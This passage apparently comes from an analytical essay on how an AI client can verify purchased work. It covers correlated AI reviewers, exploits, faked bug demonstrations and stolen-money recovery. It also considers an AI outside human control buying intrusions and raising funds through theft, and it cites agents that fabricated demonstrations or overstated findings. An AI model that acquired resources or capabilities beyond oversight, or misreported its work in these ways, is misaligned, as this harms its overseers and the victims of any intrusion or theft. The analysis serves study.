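Here κ is the average time it takes to find an error when there is one. If κ is 5 minutes, a five-minute check finds 63% of errors and a fifteen-minute check finds 95%, so each extra minute finds fewer errors than the one before. The client spends R minutes repairing each error it finds and later loses c minutes to each error it misses, where c is larger than R.

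The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of roughly q/κ, and finding it saves c − R minutes. Checking therefore pays only if q is above a threshold:

q† = κ/(c − R)

Lijo's example uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so a missed error loses the client ten hours. The threshold is then about 0.85%, and the client should check drafts if more than that share are wrong and accept them unread otherwise. A client that can't make repairs itself would have to order the work again, which makes R larger and raises the threshold, because finding an error is less useful when it is harder to fix.

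Above the threshold, the best checking time is κ ln(q/q†), which is about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts are wrong and about 18 if 30% are. In both cases the client stops when the chance that an unfound error remains has dropped to 0.85%, because another minute of checking would no longer be worth it. A better supplier therefore saves the client time but doesn't reduce the share of drafts that end up with an error, until the supplier is good enough to need no checking. Cheaper checks do reduce that share, because they lower the threshold.

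In the model, trusting a supplier too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. Suppose that more than 8.5% of drafts are wrong but the client believes the rate is ten times lower. It spends about 11.5 minutes less checking each draft, but it lets through ten times as many errors, or about 7.6 more per hundred drafts. Each of these takes up 590 minutes more than if the client had caught it, which adds 45 minutes per draft. Overall, the client loses about 33 minutes per draft. Distrusting the supplier by the same factor would waste only about 7 minutes. If the model is roughly right, a client that isn't sure how good a supplier is should therefore err on the side of suspicion.

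To test some of this, Lijo had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, review one-page financial briefs. Each brief contained nine figures from company filings, and some had one deliberately wrong figure. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time. Its instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes of work and a missed error as 10 hours, so a full check of nine lookups was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong.

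When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer nearly always made either no lookups or all nine, switching from none to nine at an error rate near 4.5%. The model had predicted a gradual increase. Lijo then took 40 briefs with a true error rate of 30% and told the reviewer the rate was 3%. The reviewer checked nothing in 29 of them, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. With the true rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. By the time values in the instructions, the reviewer given the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and lost 135 minutes to errors.

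Skipping the check was the right decision given a rate of 3%. The mistake was believing that number, and a warning didn't prevent it. When the instructions also said to treat claims about track records as unverified, 26 of 40 reviews described the 3% as unverified and then checked nothing. A supplier who can influence what the client believes about his reliability may not need to hide errors any better.

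One independent researcher wrote this paper, and the experiment is small. It used a single reviewer model with the prices written into its instructions, and Lijo planted all the errors because the drafting model made none of its own in 140 briefs. Nine lookups always caught the wrong figure, so the experiment couldn't test the prediction that a client that stops checking at the best point will always miss some errors. The reviewer and the drafter were both Claude models, and Claude also helped to write the paper. The result about false confidence is believable, but it would be good to test it with other models and on work where a full check takes more than nine steps.

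A client could also check less often once a supplier has a long clean record, but it could never safely stop altogether. Lijo calculates that the client would need to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the supplier's error rate is below the 0.85% threshold. This assumes that the supplier goes on working in the same way, and a dishonest one could do 352 careful jobs and cheat on the next. Occasional surprise checks would discourage this.

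Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI and check the result, or hand it over without checking. They find that a very small difference in checking ability can change which option is best. This is because the gain from delegating rises linearly with the share of work delegated, so if delegating some of the work is worthwhile, delegating all of it is better. A client that cannot do the task itself must either accept the work unchecked or drop the task once its checking ability falls below a certain level. Two AI systems that score almost the same on a test of checking could therefore behave very differently as clients.

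### What a second reviewer adds

A client that doesn't trust its reviewer can hire a second one and accept only work that both approve. If each reviewer passes 30% of bad transcripts and they make their mistakes independently, both will pass a given bad transcript only 9% of the time. The bad share of accepted transcripts then drops from 42% to 19%. However, the client pays for two reviews, and the share of good transcripts wrongly rejected rises from 5% to nearly 10%.

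If the reviewers always make the same mistakes, the second one adds cost without catching anything more. Real reviewers fall between this extreme and full independence. Their correlation measures how similar their errors are, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The table uses the transcript example, with each review costing $5.

| Reviewers | Bad transcripts that pass | Cost per accepted transcript | Bad share of accepted transcripts |
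|---|---|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 1% | $360 | 2.4% |
| One careless reviewer | 30% | $212 | 42% |
| Two careless reviewers, independent errors | 9% | $330 | 19% |
| Two careless reviewers, correlation of 0.56 | 21% | $259 | 34% |
| Two careless reviewers, identical errors | 30% | $222 | 42% |

The value of 0.56 comes from an experiment with AI reviewers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent reviewers would. Hossain and colleagues turn this into a number of effective reviewers:

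effective reviewers = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of reviewers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Three reviewers with a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues caution that this figure doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. In this case the majority was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than the average member.

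Adding more reviewers doesn't solve the problem, because the formula's result can never exceed 1/ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging how two sentences relate, taking the majority view of 100 people as correct. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent reviewers, and adding more similar models could not have raised that above about 2.6. On one set of questions the panel was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best member. Independent reviewers with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. The exact figures may not carry over, because Kohli chose many questions on which people disagree and most of the models were well behind those of late 2026. But Hossain and colleagues found stronger correlation among newer, more accurate models,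 so better models may not fix this.

A different type of AI reviewer may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that the two tended to make the same mistakes, even when the comparison used each vendor's more capable models. Hossain and colleagues found less overlap when they mixed strong models with weak ones, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the strong models' errors. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the number of effective reviewers, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three best models alone, because the small models made too many mistakes.

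Copies of the client would probably share even more errors than models from different companies do. The client would therefore do better to combine checks that fail for different reasons, such as a program that compares every number with its source, a skilled person, and a trial where one is safe. All the AI reviewers in these experiments were judging work that nobody had designed to fool them. A supplier who finds a mistake that all the reviewers make could get bad work past the whole panel.

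## Cyber operations

A security flaw is a mistake in software that lets someone do what its owners meant to prevent, such as reading private files or running programs on someone else's computer. An AI that was bad at cyber operations might pay for a list of flaws, an exploit that uses one of them, or a whole intrusion into someone's network. The exploit is about as easy to check as any work can be. Checking the list can take more work than writing it, and the AI may have no way to check some claims about the intrusion.

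### Why a working exploit is cheap to check

A client can test an exploit by running it against a copy of the target program on an isolated computer and checking whether it allows something an outsider shouldn't be able to do. One success is enough to show that the exploit can get past the program's protections. The test takes seconds once the copy is ready. The client doesn't need to know why the exploit works, and can repeat the test without alerting anyone who uses the real system.

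Writing the exploit costs far more than testing it. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic turned a known flaw in the Linux kernel into a working exploit in under a day, for less than $2,000 of computing. If testing that exploit took $0.10 of rented computer time, the checking ratio would be about 0.00005.

Most of the cost of checking an exploit comes from building a copy of the target system. A client can download and install free software, but may not know enough about a company's private system to copy it. One copy can test many exploits, so the cost per exploit falls as the client buys more. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) reused test environments in this way to scan 50 widely used software projects. The researchers reviewed the environments by hand, then let software judge every demonstration that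 their AI models wrote. The scan produced 17,574 suspected flaws. For 1,212 of them, tests accepted a demonstration that the flaw was real, and for 510, a demonstration that an attacker could gain something from it on a realistic installation. The scan cost $2,828, or about 16 cents per suspected flaw and $5.55 per accepted demonstration of an attack. These figures leave out the researchers' time. The number of false acceptances among the 510 is uncertain because the researchers selected only 100 findings for manual review.

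The drop from 1,212 to 510 shows why the client has to state exactly what it needs proved. A flaw may crash a program without letting anyone in, or other protections may stop an attacker from using it. A client that needs a way in should therefore ask for a demonstration of gaining access, not only a proof of concept, which is a runnable demonstration that the flaw is real. A failed test also proves less than a successful one because, as Shakevsky and colleagues point out, another exploit might still succeed.

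*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what AI can do in vulnerability research, reports a comparison by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts. At that rate, a client would need about eight attempts on average to get one that worked, and could discard the seven failures with almost no effort.

Lbath and colleagues also found that, by November 2026, AI systems, including downloadable models, could confirm or reject suspected flaws without human help about as reliably as experts. An AI that was weak in this domain could probably have another AI run its checks. The survey has not been peer reviewed, and AI agents did much of the collecting and scoring, although two researchers reviewed all the results by hand.

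### Suspected flaws

If a supplier sends only a written argument that part of a program looks unsafe, the client has to look for an example itself.

In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 300 runs in which an AI model, Qwen3.8-Flash, searched open-source software for flaws, and used another AI to label how it spent its time. Checking took up 73.8% of the time, and checking one suspected flaw took 11.1 times as long as coming up with it. In an average run, the model suspected 32 flaws, started checking 24 and gave up on 63% of those, so it finished checking about nine. In ordinary office work, by comparison, an expert's review took about a quarter as long as the task. The 11.1 figure comes from a single model and depends on the other AI having labelled the steps correctly.

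Zhang and colleagues used this difference to build RedHerring, a defence that adds decoys to a program. Each decoy looks like code that lets outside input reach a dangerous operation, but a condition that no input can meet blocks the way. To be sure that a decoy is harmless, someone has to show that no input ever gets through, which is easy for the defender because the defender has a secret.

One version of the condition requires a whole number whose square leaves a remainder of A when divided by N. If N is 15 and A is 2, no such number exists. Since 15 is 3 × 5, any number that leaves 2 when divided by 15 also leaves 2 when divided by 3, but a square divided by 3 always leaves 0 or 1. With N this small, anybody could find this out by trying all 15 remainders. In a real decoy, N is the product of two very large prime numbers that only the defender knows. The defender can quickly check the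 condition against each prime, but nobody knows a fast method that works without them. The defender also picks A so that a standard shortcut for spotting impossible cases is inconclusive.

In a test of the decoys, five AI models searched for flaws in 70 test cases from 33 projects, with up to three hours for each case. Adding five decoys to each case cut the number of real flaws they found by between 38.7% and 60.4%, depending on the model. In one run, the model wrote that it suspected a red herring but kept returning to the same code, and it submitted five demonstrations that didn't work. Zhang and colleagues also warned Qwen3.8-Flash that the code might contain decoys, but it still found 37.2% fewer flaws than it did with the same warning and no decoys. The warning also made it find fewer flaws in code without decoys, presumably because it became suspicious of real ones.

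A client that pays for suspected flaws will also pay for decoys, because they are designed to look suspicious. It can avoid this by paying only for working demonstrations, since nobody can exploit a decoy, but decoys would still slow its suppliers down. If they cut a supplier's finds by 38.7% to 60.4% in the same time, each real flaw would cost 1.6 to 2.5 times as much. None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the strongest models of 2026 might lose less time.

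### Who has to supply the proof

Software maintainers already receive large numbers of unproven reports. Lbath and colleagues found that the share that were real ranged from about 5% in 2025 at curl, a widely used data transfer tool, to 97% at wolfSSL, an encryption library. The reports were free, but if an engineer took an hour to check each one, at a cost of $100, curl would spend about $2,000 on checking for each real flaw and wolfSSL about $103.

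If reporters have to attach a working demonstration, they do most of that hour's work themselves, and those with nothing to demonstrate have little reason to submit a report. Two bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, have adopted this rule, but Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of its effect.

Anthropic's reports to maintainers give some indirect evidence that earlier checking helps. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed 25% of the 1,871 flaws that a security firm reviewed first, but only 5% of the 3,216 that Anthropic sent directly. However, Lbath and colleagues caution that reporting programmes differ in other ways, including the age and severity of the flaws, so the review may not explain the gap.

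An AI client could apply the same rule to its suppliers and refuse to pay for anything that doesn't run. It would miss some real flaws because they are hard to demonstrate, and it would have to deal with suppliers who send demonstrations that only appear to work.

### Fake demonstrations

In *ANYPoC*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how often AI agents fake demonstrations of software bugs. They collected 96 reports of real bugs (not all of them security flaws) and 96 false reports, covering seven large software projects, including the Firefox browser. They then asked Claude Code and Codex, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, either to demonstrate each bug or to say that they couldn't. Claude Code failed to reject 96% of the false reports, and Codex failed to reject 85%. In nearly all of these failures, the agent submitted a "demonstration" of a bug that didn't exist.

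The researchers describe three ways in which a demonstration could be invalid:

- It was a separate program that imitated the software and never touched the real code.
- It depended on internal parts of the software, invalid data or an unrealistic set-up, when the bug should have appeared in normal use.
- It failed with an error that had nothing to do with the reported bug.

All three might satisfy a client who checks only that something goes wrong when the demonstration runs. *PoC-Gym* (2026) found similar tricks when AI models wrote demonstrations for 20 known flaws in Java programs. Some demonstrations had the expected result written into the code, and others simulated the flaw. Many looked valid when they ran, and the test caught them only by tracing whether the program had executed the flawed code. This method works for known flaws, but a client buying a new one has to rely on the supplier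 to say where it is.

Zhao and colleagues built a more demanding process, also called ANYPoC, that uses three agents. The first checks the facts in the report against the software's code and documentation. The second writes a demonstration and runs it. The third reruns the demonstration in a fresh copy, without seeing the second agent's reasoning, and relies only on its own results. The table compares this process with the ordinary agents.

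| System | Real bugs demonstrated (of 96) | False reports rejected (of 96) | Bad share of the demonstrations returned | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 43 | 4 | 77% | $2.42 |
| ANYPoC using Claude Code | 62 | 82 | 24% | $5.02 |
| Codex | 47 | 14 | 72% | $1.26 |
| ANYPoC using Codex | 61 | 92 | 9% | $2.61 |

Claude Code, an ordinary agent, cost about $11 for each valid demonstration, and the ANYPoC version cost about $16. But someone would have to sort the valid demonstrations from the bad ones, and 143 of Claude Code's 186 were bad, compared with 20 of the ANYPoC version's 82. The ANYPoC version is cheaper overall if sorting costs more than about $1.60 per demonstration, which is less than the cost of a minute or two of an expert's time.

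The results may slightly overstate ANYPoC's performance, because it had already rejected half of the false reports in an earlier search. It did about as well on the other half, which came from the software's public bug trackers, so this probably didn't matter much. More importantly, ANYPoC gave up on about 30% of the real bugs. A client using it would therefore reject many valid reports along with most of the false ones.

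On average, about 15 false reports got past the first two agents, and the third, which reran the demonstration, caught only six or seven of them. These were the most convincing false reports, since they had already fooled two agents, and the third agent may well have shared the others' blind spots because all three used the same model. Most of the rejections came from the first agent, which needed to understand the code. A client without that understanding would have to rely more on the test itself. It could build its own copy of the software with ordinary settings, decide in advance what result would count, and ignore any logs or videos from the supplier.

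### How much a flaw matters

A client may also want to know how serious a flaw is, but can't fully judge this from a test copy. Severity depends on how the owner has set up the software, who can reach it, and what access an attacker would already need.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives figures on whether the software flaws an AI reports are real and whether it rates their severity correctly. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical, the top two of four grades. Six security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of these. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating, so the model had overrated the severity of about 28% of those assessed.

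Skilled people had to do a lot of work to assess a flaw. They reproduced it, reassessed its severity, looked for an existing fix and wrote a report for the maintainers. Anthropic says progress used to depend on how fast people could find flaws and now depends on how fast they can verify, disclose and patch them. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

Help Net Security later reported that Echo, a software security company, had analyzed 27 of the model's findings listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws. The model had rated eight of them critical, but only one kept that rating after outside scoring. Of the 27 ratings, 14 were wrong, and 13 of those were too high.

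This result is compatible with Anthropic's 62.4%, though it sounds much worse. The model rated 23 of the 27 flaws high or critical, and outside scoring put 17 in those two grades. The model was fairly good at separating serious flaws from minor ones but poor at picking out the worst. Echo also warned that the findings sent for review were probably not a random selection, so the share of real flaws among the rest could be lower.

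In one case, the model rated a flaw in Temporal Server critical, but its maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to use it. In another, the model rated the flaw critical, an outside firm rated it high and the maintainers settled on medium. Even skilled reviewers disagreed until someone who knew how people used the software looked at it. A client interested in one organisation would need to know how it had set up its systems. Its staff know this, but asking them could expose the client.

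### Claims about a live intrusion

Lbath and colleagues' assessment stops at the proof that a flaw is real and doesn't cover what an attacker does with it afterwards. Checking that later work is much harder, because the client can no longer rely on a private copy.

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report on a group that it called GTG-1002 and believed to be working for the Chinese state. The group had used Claude to carry out much of the campaign. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, claiming to have login details that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check Claude's claims, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The account rests on Anthropic's own investigation.

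Checking that a login works would take a client much less effort than checking that information is secret. One login attempt is enough, but the client has to make it on the real system, where it may leave a record, because a test copy doesn't have the real accounts. To check that information is secret, the client would have to establish that nobody has published it. A good search would catch the obvious cases, but it couldn't rule out every other one.

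**Detection.** The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could confirm each step forward, because a flaw either let them in or didn't, but they had no similar way to confirm that nobody was watching. Lbath and colleagues report that the agents found and used previously unknown flaws in outside systems over days to weeks, without human direction. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and published a technical timeline that month, so its records had evidently captured a good deal of the agents' activity.

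An intruder that sees no reaction can't be sure it went undetected, because defenders may notice a break-in and stay quiet. Zhang and colleagues describe an older defence that sends a detected attacker to a decoy system, where the attack appears to succeed while the defender watches and feeds the attacker false information. A client could therefore accept a supplier's exploit that seemed to work on the real target but had only worked on a decoy.

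**The access will last.** This claim covers every future day, and the owner can end the access at any time by fixing the flaw. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that other people independently find about 5.7% of secretly held flaws each year. That figure may be out of date, because in the systems where the age of a flaw is known, people reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often in the summer and autumn of 2026 as in 2025. If the chance of rediscovery has risen by the same factor, it would now be between a third and two-thirds a year, but nobody has measured this.

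However, software flaws often stay open for months after they are found. In a large sample of reports to software companies, the median time from report to fix has been between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016, and many organisations install the fix later still. A client can check its access repeatedly, but each check might alert the defenders. If each check had a 1% chance of alerting them, daily checks for a month would have a 26% chance.

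A tool that works on a test copy may fail on the real target, because the copy can be easier to break into. Help Net Security reports that Mythos Preview turned known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits in 181 of 250 trials, but Anthropic had removed the browser's sandbox and some of its other protections for the test. Shakevsky and colleagues acknowledge that their own test environments can be inaccurate when a system depends on special hardware or on another company's login service. A client can make its copy more realistic by including the protections it knows the target has, but it can't copy protections it doesn't know about or the staff who watch the network.

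### What each check costs

The table applies the pricing procedure to the four things a client might buy. The costs of an exploit test are for software the client can install itself.

| Step | Working exploit | Suspected flaw | Severity rating | Live intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to believe | This code works on this software | There is a flaw here | The flaw matters where the client needs it to | The access is real, secret and lasting |
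| Cheapest useful check | Run it on a copy | Try to build a demonstration | Ask someone who knows how the owner uses the software | Use the access, which tests only whether it is real |
| Money | Cents per run, plus the copy | $2.61 to $5.02 per report for Zhao and colleagues' process | Several hours of an expert's time, at a guess | Little |
| Feedback delay | Seconds | Minutes to hours | Days | Months, or no clear answer |
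| Expertise | Little | Much the same as finding flaws | Knowledge of one organisation's systems | The defenders' own view of their network |
| Exposure | Low on an isolated computer | Low | Higher if the client has to ask insiders | High, because each check touches the target |
| False acceptance | Low if the client sets up the test | 4% to 15% of false reports | Roughly 3 in 10 real flaws in Anthropic's sample were overrated | Unknown |
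| False rejection | Higher if the copy differs from the target | About 3 in 10 real bugs | Unknown | Unknown |
| Room for the supplier to cheat | Small, but a fake can pass a careless test | Large | Large | Very large |

The table leaves out a risk that comes before any check. Someone who sells an exploit knows what it is for, and could report the buyer, sell the same flaw to other people or tell the software's maintainers about it. The client also has to run code written by a stranger who is good at breaking into computers, so it needs a properly isolated test machine. The client could avoid the human seller by running a downloadable model on its own computers, which would remove most of the exposure from buying an exploit but not from using one.

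## Finance

An AI that hires suppliers needs money to pay them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest that an AI outside human control might raise money as North Korea does, through cyber intrusions and cryptocurrency theft, and spend it on more ambitious projects. It might also earn money by ordinary work, or hire people to collect, manage or invest it. Some of this work is almost as easy to check as an exploit. The client can confirm that a supplier has sent $10,000 by looking at its account balance, but it may need more than a decade to find out whether the supplier can invest that money well.

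### Receiving money

A payment starts with an instruction to move money. It settles when the money moves, which for banks means changing entries in the accounts they hold with each other or with a central bank. It is final when the sender can no longer cancel it.

Large transfers between banks are usually final as soon as they settle, but card payments and direct debits can be reversed later. Americans generally have about 60 days after a bank statement to dispute a debit they didn't authorise, and card networks commonly allow about four months for a dispute. A card payment can therefore appear in an account within two days and be reversed three months later.

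Cryptocurrency payments settle on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain by adding batches of transactions called blocks. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes. If two versions of the ledger conflict, the computers adopt the one that took more computing work to build, so someone with a lot of computing power could try to build a rival version that leaves out a recent payment. An attacker with a tenth of the network's power has about a 20% chance of succeeding after one block and 0.02% after six, so people who receive large sums in bitcoin often wait about an hour. Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, normally makes payments final in about 13 minutes, and anyone who reversed one after that would forfeit a very large deposit.

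Checking that money has arrived costs almost nothing. Anyone can read a public blockchain for free, so the client doesn't have to trust the supplier's screenshot. If a supplier charges $100 to collect a debt and the lookup costs a tenth of a cent, the checking ratio is 0.00001. A bank balance is nearly as easy to read, but a person or company has to hold the account and could empty it.

### Keeping money

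An account balance can prove the existence claim that money has arrived, but it can't prove that the money will stay, which is a claim about every later day. Even when a payment is final, a court can order the recipient to pay it back, a bank can block the account, and some cryptocurrency issuers can freeze their tokens. Three large thefts show how much the difference between receiving money and keeping it matters.

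In February 2016, thieves sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York false instructions to move $951 million out of the account of Bangladesh's central bank, Bangladesh Bank. The New York Fed approved five requests, worth $101 million, and refused the other 30. According to Fortune (2016), the New York Fed had flagged those 30 for a sanctions review and only later suspected fraud. One of the five payments was $20 million to a non-existent charity in Sri Lanka. According to ISACA's *Lessons Learned From the Bangladesh Bank Heist*, a Sri Lankan bank thought the sum was too large for the country, Deutsche Bank stopped the payment because of a typing error, and Bangladesh Bank got the money back.

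The other $81 million reached the Philippines. Bangladesh Bank didn't discover the fraud until two days after the transfers, partly because of a printer error, according to Financial Advisor. Insurance Journal's *Hackers in Bangladesh Bank Cyber Heist Pocketed About $70M; NY Fed Criticized* (2016) reported that the country's finance minister expected that April to recover at most $10 million of the $81 million. By his estimate, the thieves kept about 7% of what they had asked for.

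**Bybit.** In February 2025, thieves took about 401,000 ether, Ethereum's currency, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. It was worth about $1.5 billion at the time, according to Gulf News' *Bybit sues North Korea and Lazarus Group over $1.5 billion crypto hack*. Investigators could trace the ether on the public ledger, but because it has no issuer that can freeze it, they could stop it only when it reached a business willing to cooperate. Almost 18 months later, Bybit (2026) announced that it had recovered about $48.4 million and that more than 28 exchanges and custodians had frozen another $30.5 million. Together, that is about 5% of the theft. These figures come from Bybit, which had an interest in showing progress.

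**Binance.** In October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Much of it was in stablecoins, tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. CBS News' *How hard is it to recover the $6.3 billion hackers stole* reports that the theft took about 20 minutes, and that within an hour two stablecoin issuers, Circle and Tether, had frozen $2.4 billion. Another $2.4 billion or so was in bitcoin and ether, which no issuer can freeze. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, a company that tracks stolen cryptocurrency, told CBS News that the best chance of recovering that part would be if the thieves tried to convert it into ordinary money.

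| | Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | Bybit, 2025 | Binance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum requested or taken | $951 million requested, $101 million paid | About $1.5 billion taken | About $6.34 billion taken |
| Frozen | Little | $30.5 million | About $3 billion |
| Returned | $20 million, with up to $10 million more expected | $48.4 million | $27.8 million in the first return |

Someone who checked the balances just after the Binance theft would have concluded that the thieves had $6.34 billion, but an hour later the thieves couldn't spend about 38% of it.

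The victims also had trouble getting frozen money back. The Block's *DOJ seeks $1.17 billion in USDC tied to Binance hack* (2026) explains that Circle could block its tokens but not move them, so it agreed to issue replacements to the US government if a court ordered the forfeiture. Another issuer, BitGo, could move frozen tokens without the holder's consent. Jeong's *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost* reports that BitGo sent Binance $27.8 million, the first stolen money to come back and about 0.4% of the loss.

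These were enormous thefts, and the victims noticed them within days at most. An AI that earned money by ordinary work would face far less risk of losing it, at least until somebody discovered what it was doing. Its accounts could then all be blocked at once, so the client can't treat the risk to each payment as independent.

The client also has to worry about where a supplier got the money. Stolen money looks the same in a balance as money the supplier earned, but its owner may try to recover it.

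### Judging a trading strategy

Suppose a supplier offers the client a trading strategy, a set of rules for deciding what to buy and sell. The client has to judge whether it will do better than a safe investment. Past profits are evidence that it will, but a worthless strategy can also profit by luck.

Investors use the Sharpe ratio to compare returns with risk. It is a strategy's average yearly return above that of a safe investment, such as short-term government debt, divided by the standard deviation of that yearly excess return, which measures how much it varies. A strategy that beats government debt by an average of 5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. American shares as a whole have achieved roughly that over the long run.

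The Sharpe ratio, S, also determines how long the client has to wait to tell skill from luck. After T years, the standard error of the average return (the typical size of the error in it) is the standard deviation divided by √T. Dividing the average by its standard error gives the t-statistic:

t = S√T

By convention, a result counts as statistically significant if t is at least 1.96. A worthless strategy would reach that level by luck only 2.5% of the time. Solving for T gives the number of years the client needs:

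T = (1.96/S)²

A good strategy has only a 50% chance of passing after this long, because its measured t-statistic is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. To pass a good strategy 80% of the time, the client has to replace 1.96 with 2.8 when calculating how long the test must run.

| Sharpe ratio | Years needed for a 50% chance of passing | Years needed for an 80% chance of passing |
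|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.4 | 31.4 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Measuring returns daily instead of yearly does not help. A year has about 252 trading days, so daily measurement gives 252 times as many observations, which reduces the noise in the average by a factor of √252. But the average daily return is also smaller relative to its volatility by a factor of √252, so the two effects cancel out.

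A client can check a trader's skill faster if the trader makes more independent bets. Suppose a trader wins 51% of equal-sized bets at even odds. If he makes 100 bets a year, his Sharpe ratio is 0.2, and the client needs about 96 years of returns to reach a t-statistic of 1.96. If he makes 10,000 bets a year with the same win rate, his Sharpe ratio is 2, and the client needs about one year. Some trading strategies are therefore fairly quick to check. Most investment advice takes longer to check because it involves a few large decisions a year, and those decisions often depend on the same events.

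A supplier can also design a worthless strategy that looks good for years. Suppose a strategy gains 1% in 99 months out of 100 and loses 99% in the other month. Its average return is zero, but it has a 79% chance of getting through two years without a loss and a 55% chance of getting through five. Until the loss, its returns would hardly vary, so its measured Sharpe ratio would be enormous. The formula for T assumes that returns vary fairly regularly, and it fails badly when the main risk is a rare disaster that hasn't happened yet. To catch this, the client would have to look at what the strategy holds and work out what could ruin it, which takes some of the skill the client lacks.

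A real advantage can also disappear. When other traders discover a good strategy, they buy the same assets, push up the price and use up the profit. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 could easily lose its advantage before the client had confirmed that it was real.

### Picking the best of many

When a check is reliable, a client can buy many attempts from mediocre suppliers and keep the best one. This can backfire with trading strategies, because the strategy with the best record may be the luckiest one.

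If a client tests 100 worthless strategies, their t-statistics will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the highest will be about 2.5 on average. There is a 92% chance that at least one will pass the 1.96 test. On five years of data, a t-statistic of 2.5 corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of about 1.1, which would be excellent if it were real.

A supplier can do the same thing before the client sees a strategy. A backtest measures how a strategy would have performed on past prices, and a computer can run thousands in an afternoon. If the supplier tries 45 worthless strategies on five years of prices, the best will have a Sharpe ratio of about 1 on average. The client sees only that backtest and doesn't know about the other 44. Choosing rules that fit the accidents of past prices is called backtest overfitting.

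If the client knew that the supplier had tried 100 strategies, it could raise the required t-statistic from 1.96 to about 3.5, which would return the chance of any worthless strategy passing to about 2.5%. But a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would then need about 12 years of returns to have a 50% chance of passing, and the supplier could lie about how many strategies he had tried.

Counting only returns made after the client receives the strategy is safer, since nobody can fit rules to prices that don't exist yet. But the client then has to wait for a new track record to build up from zero. And if it collects strategies from 100 suppliers and keeps the one that does best over the next year, that strategy may still have done best by luck.

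The same calculation applies to live trading contests between AI models. In a three-month contest, a model would need a Sharpe ratio of about 3.9 to reach a t-statistic of 1.96. If ten models with no skill competed, the winner's measured Sharpe ratio would be about 3 on average. The contest could show that a model placed sensible orders and didn't lose everything, but it would be very weak evidence of which model was the best investor. A client can't run next year's market thousands of times to get more data, whereas it can test a persuasive message on thousands of people at once, though with noisy results.

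Even after waiting long enough, a client will accept many worthless strategies if few of those on offer are good. Suppose 5% of them have a Sharpe ratio of 1 and the rest are worthless. The client watches each for 7.8 years, so it accepts 80% of the good ones and 2.5% of the worthless ones. By the earlier formula, about 37% of the strategies it accepts will be worthless.

### Accounts and audits

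Checking a company's accounts is easier than checking a trading strategy but harder than checking a payment. An AI might need to check accounts if it hired someone to run a business or look after its money. It would have to believe that nothing important in them was wrong. That is a claim about every record, but the records are limited in number and describe past events.

An auditor tests a company's records against evidence. To check a sale, for example, she can trace it to the customer's order, the invoice and the delivery record. Checking whether the company left out a debt is harder, because there is no entry to trace.

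*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models could do and review audit work for six fictional companies in manufacturing and staffing, with an average of 179 files each. The models had to complete 45 workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors record their tests, evidence and conclusions. In a separate experiment, ten models each reviewed an identical set of 45 workpapers that other AI models had filled in. They had to correct any errors and leave correct work alone.

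Each workpaper had its own list of criteria, about ten on average, and passed only if it met every one that applied. Before review, 13 of the 45 workpapers passed. After review by Claude Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, 28 passed. The other nine models raised the number to between 15 and 21, and review made some workpapers worse. A client that assumed the best reviewer had fixed everything would have accepted 17 workpapers that still contained an error, or 38% of the total.

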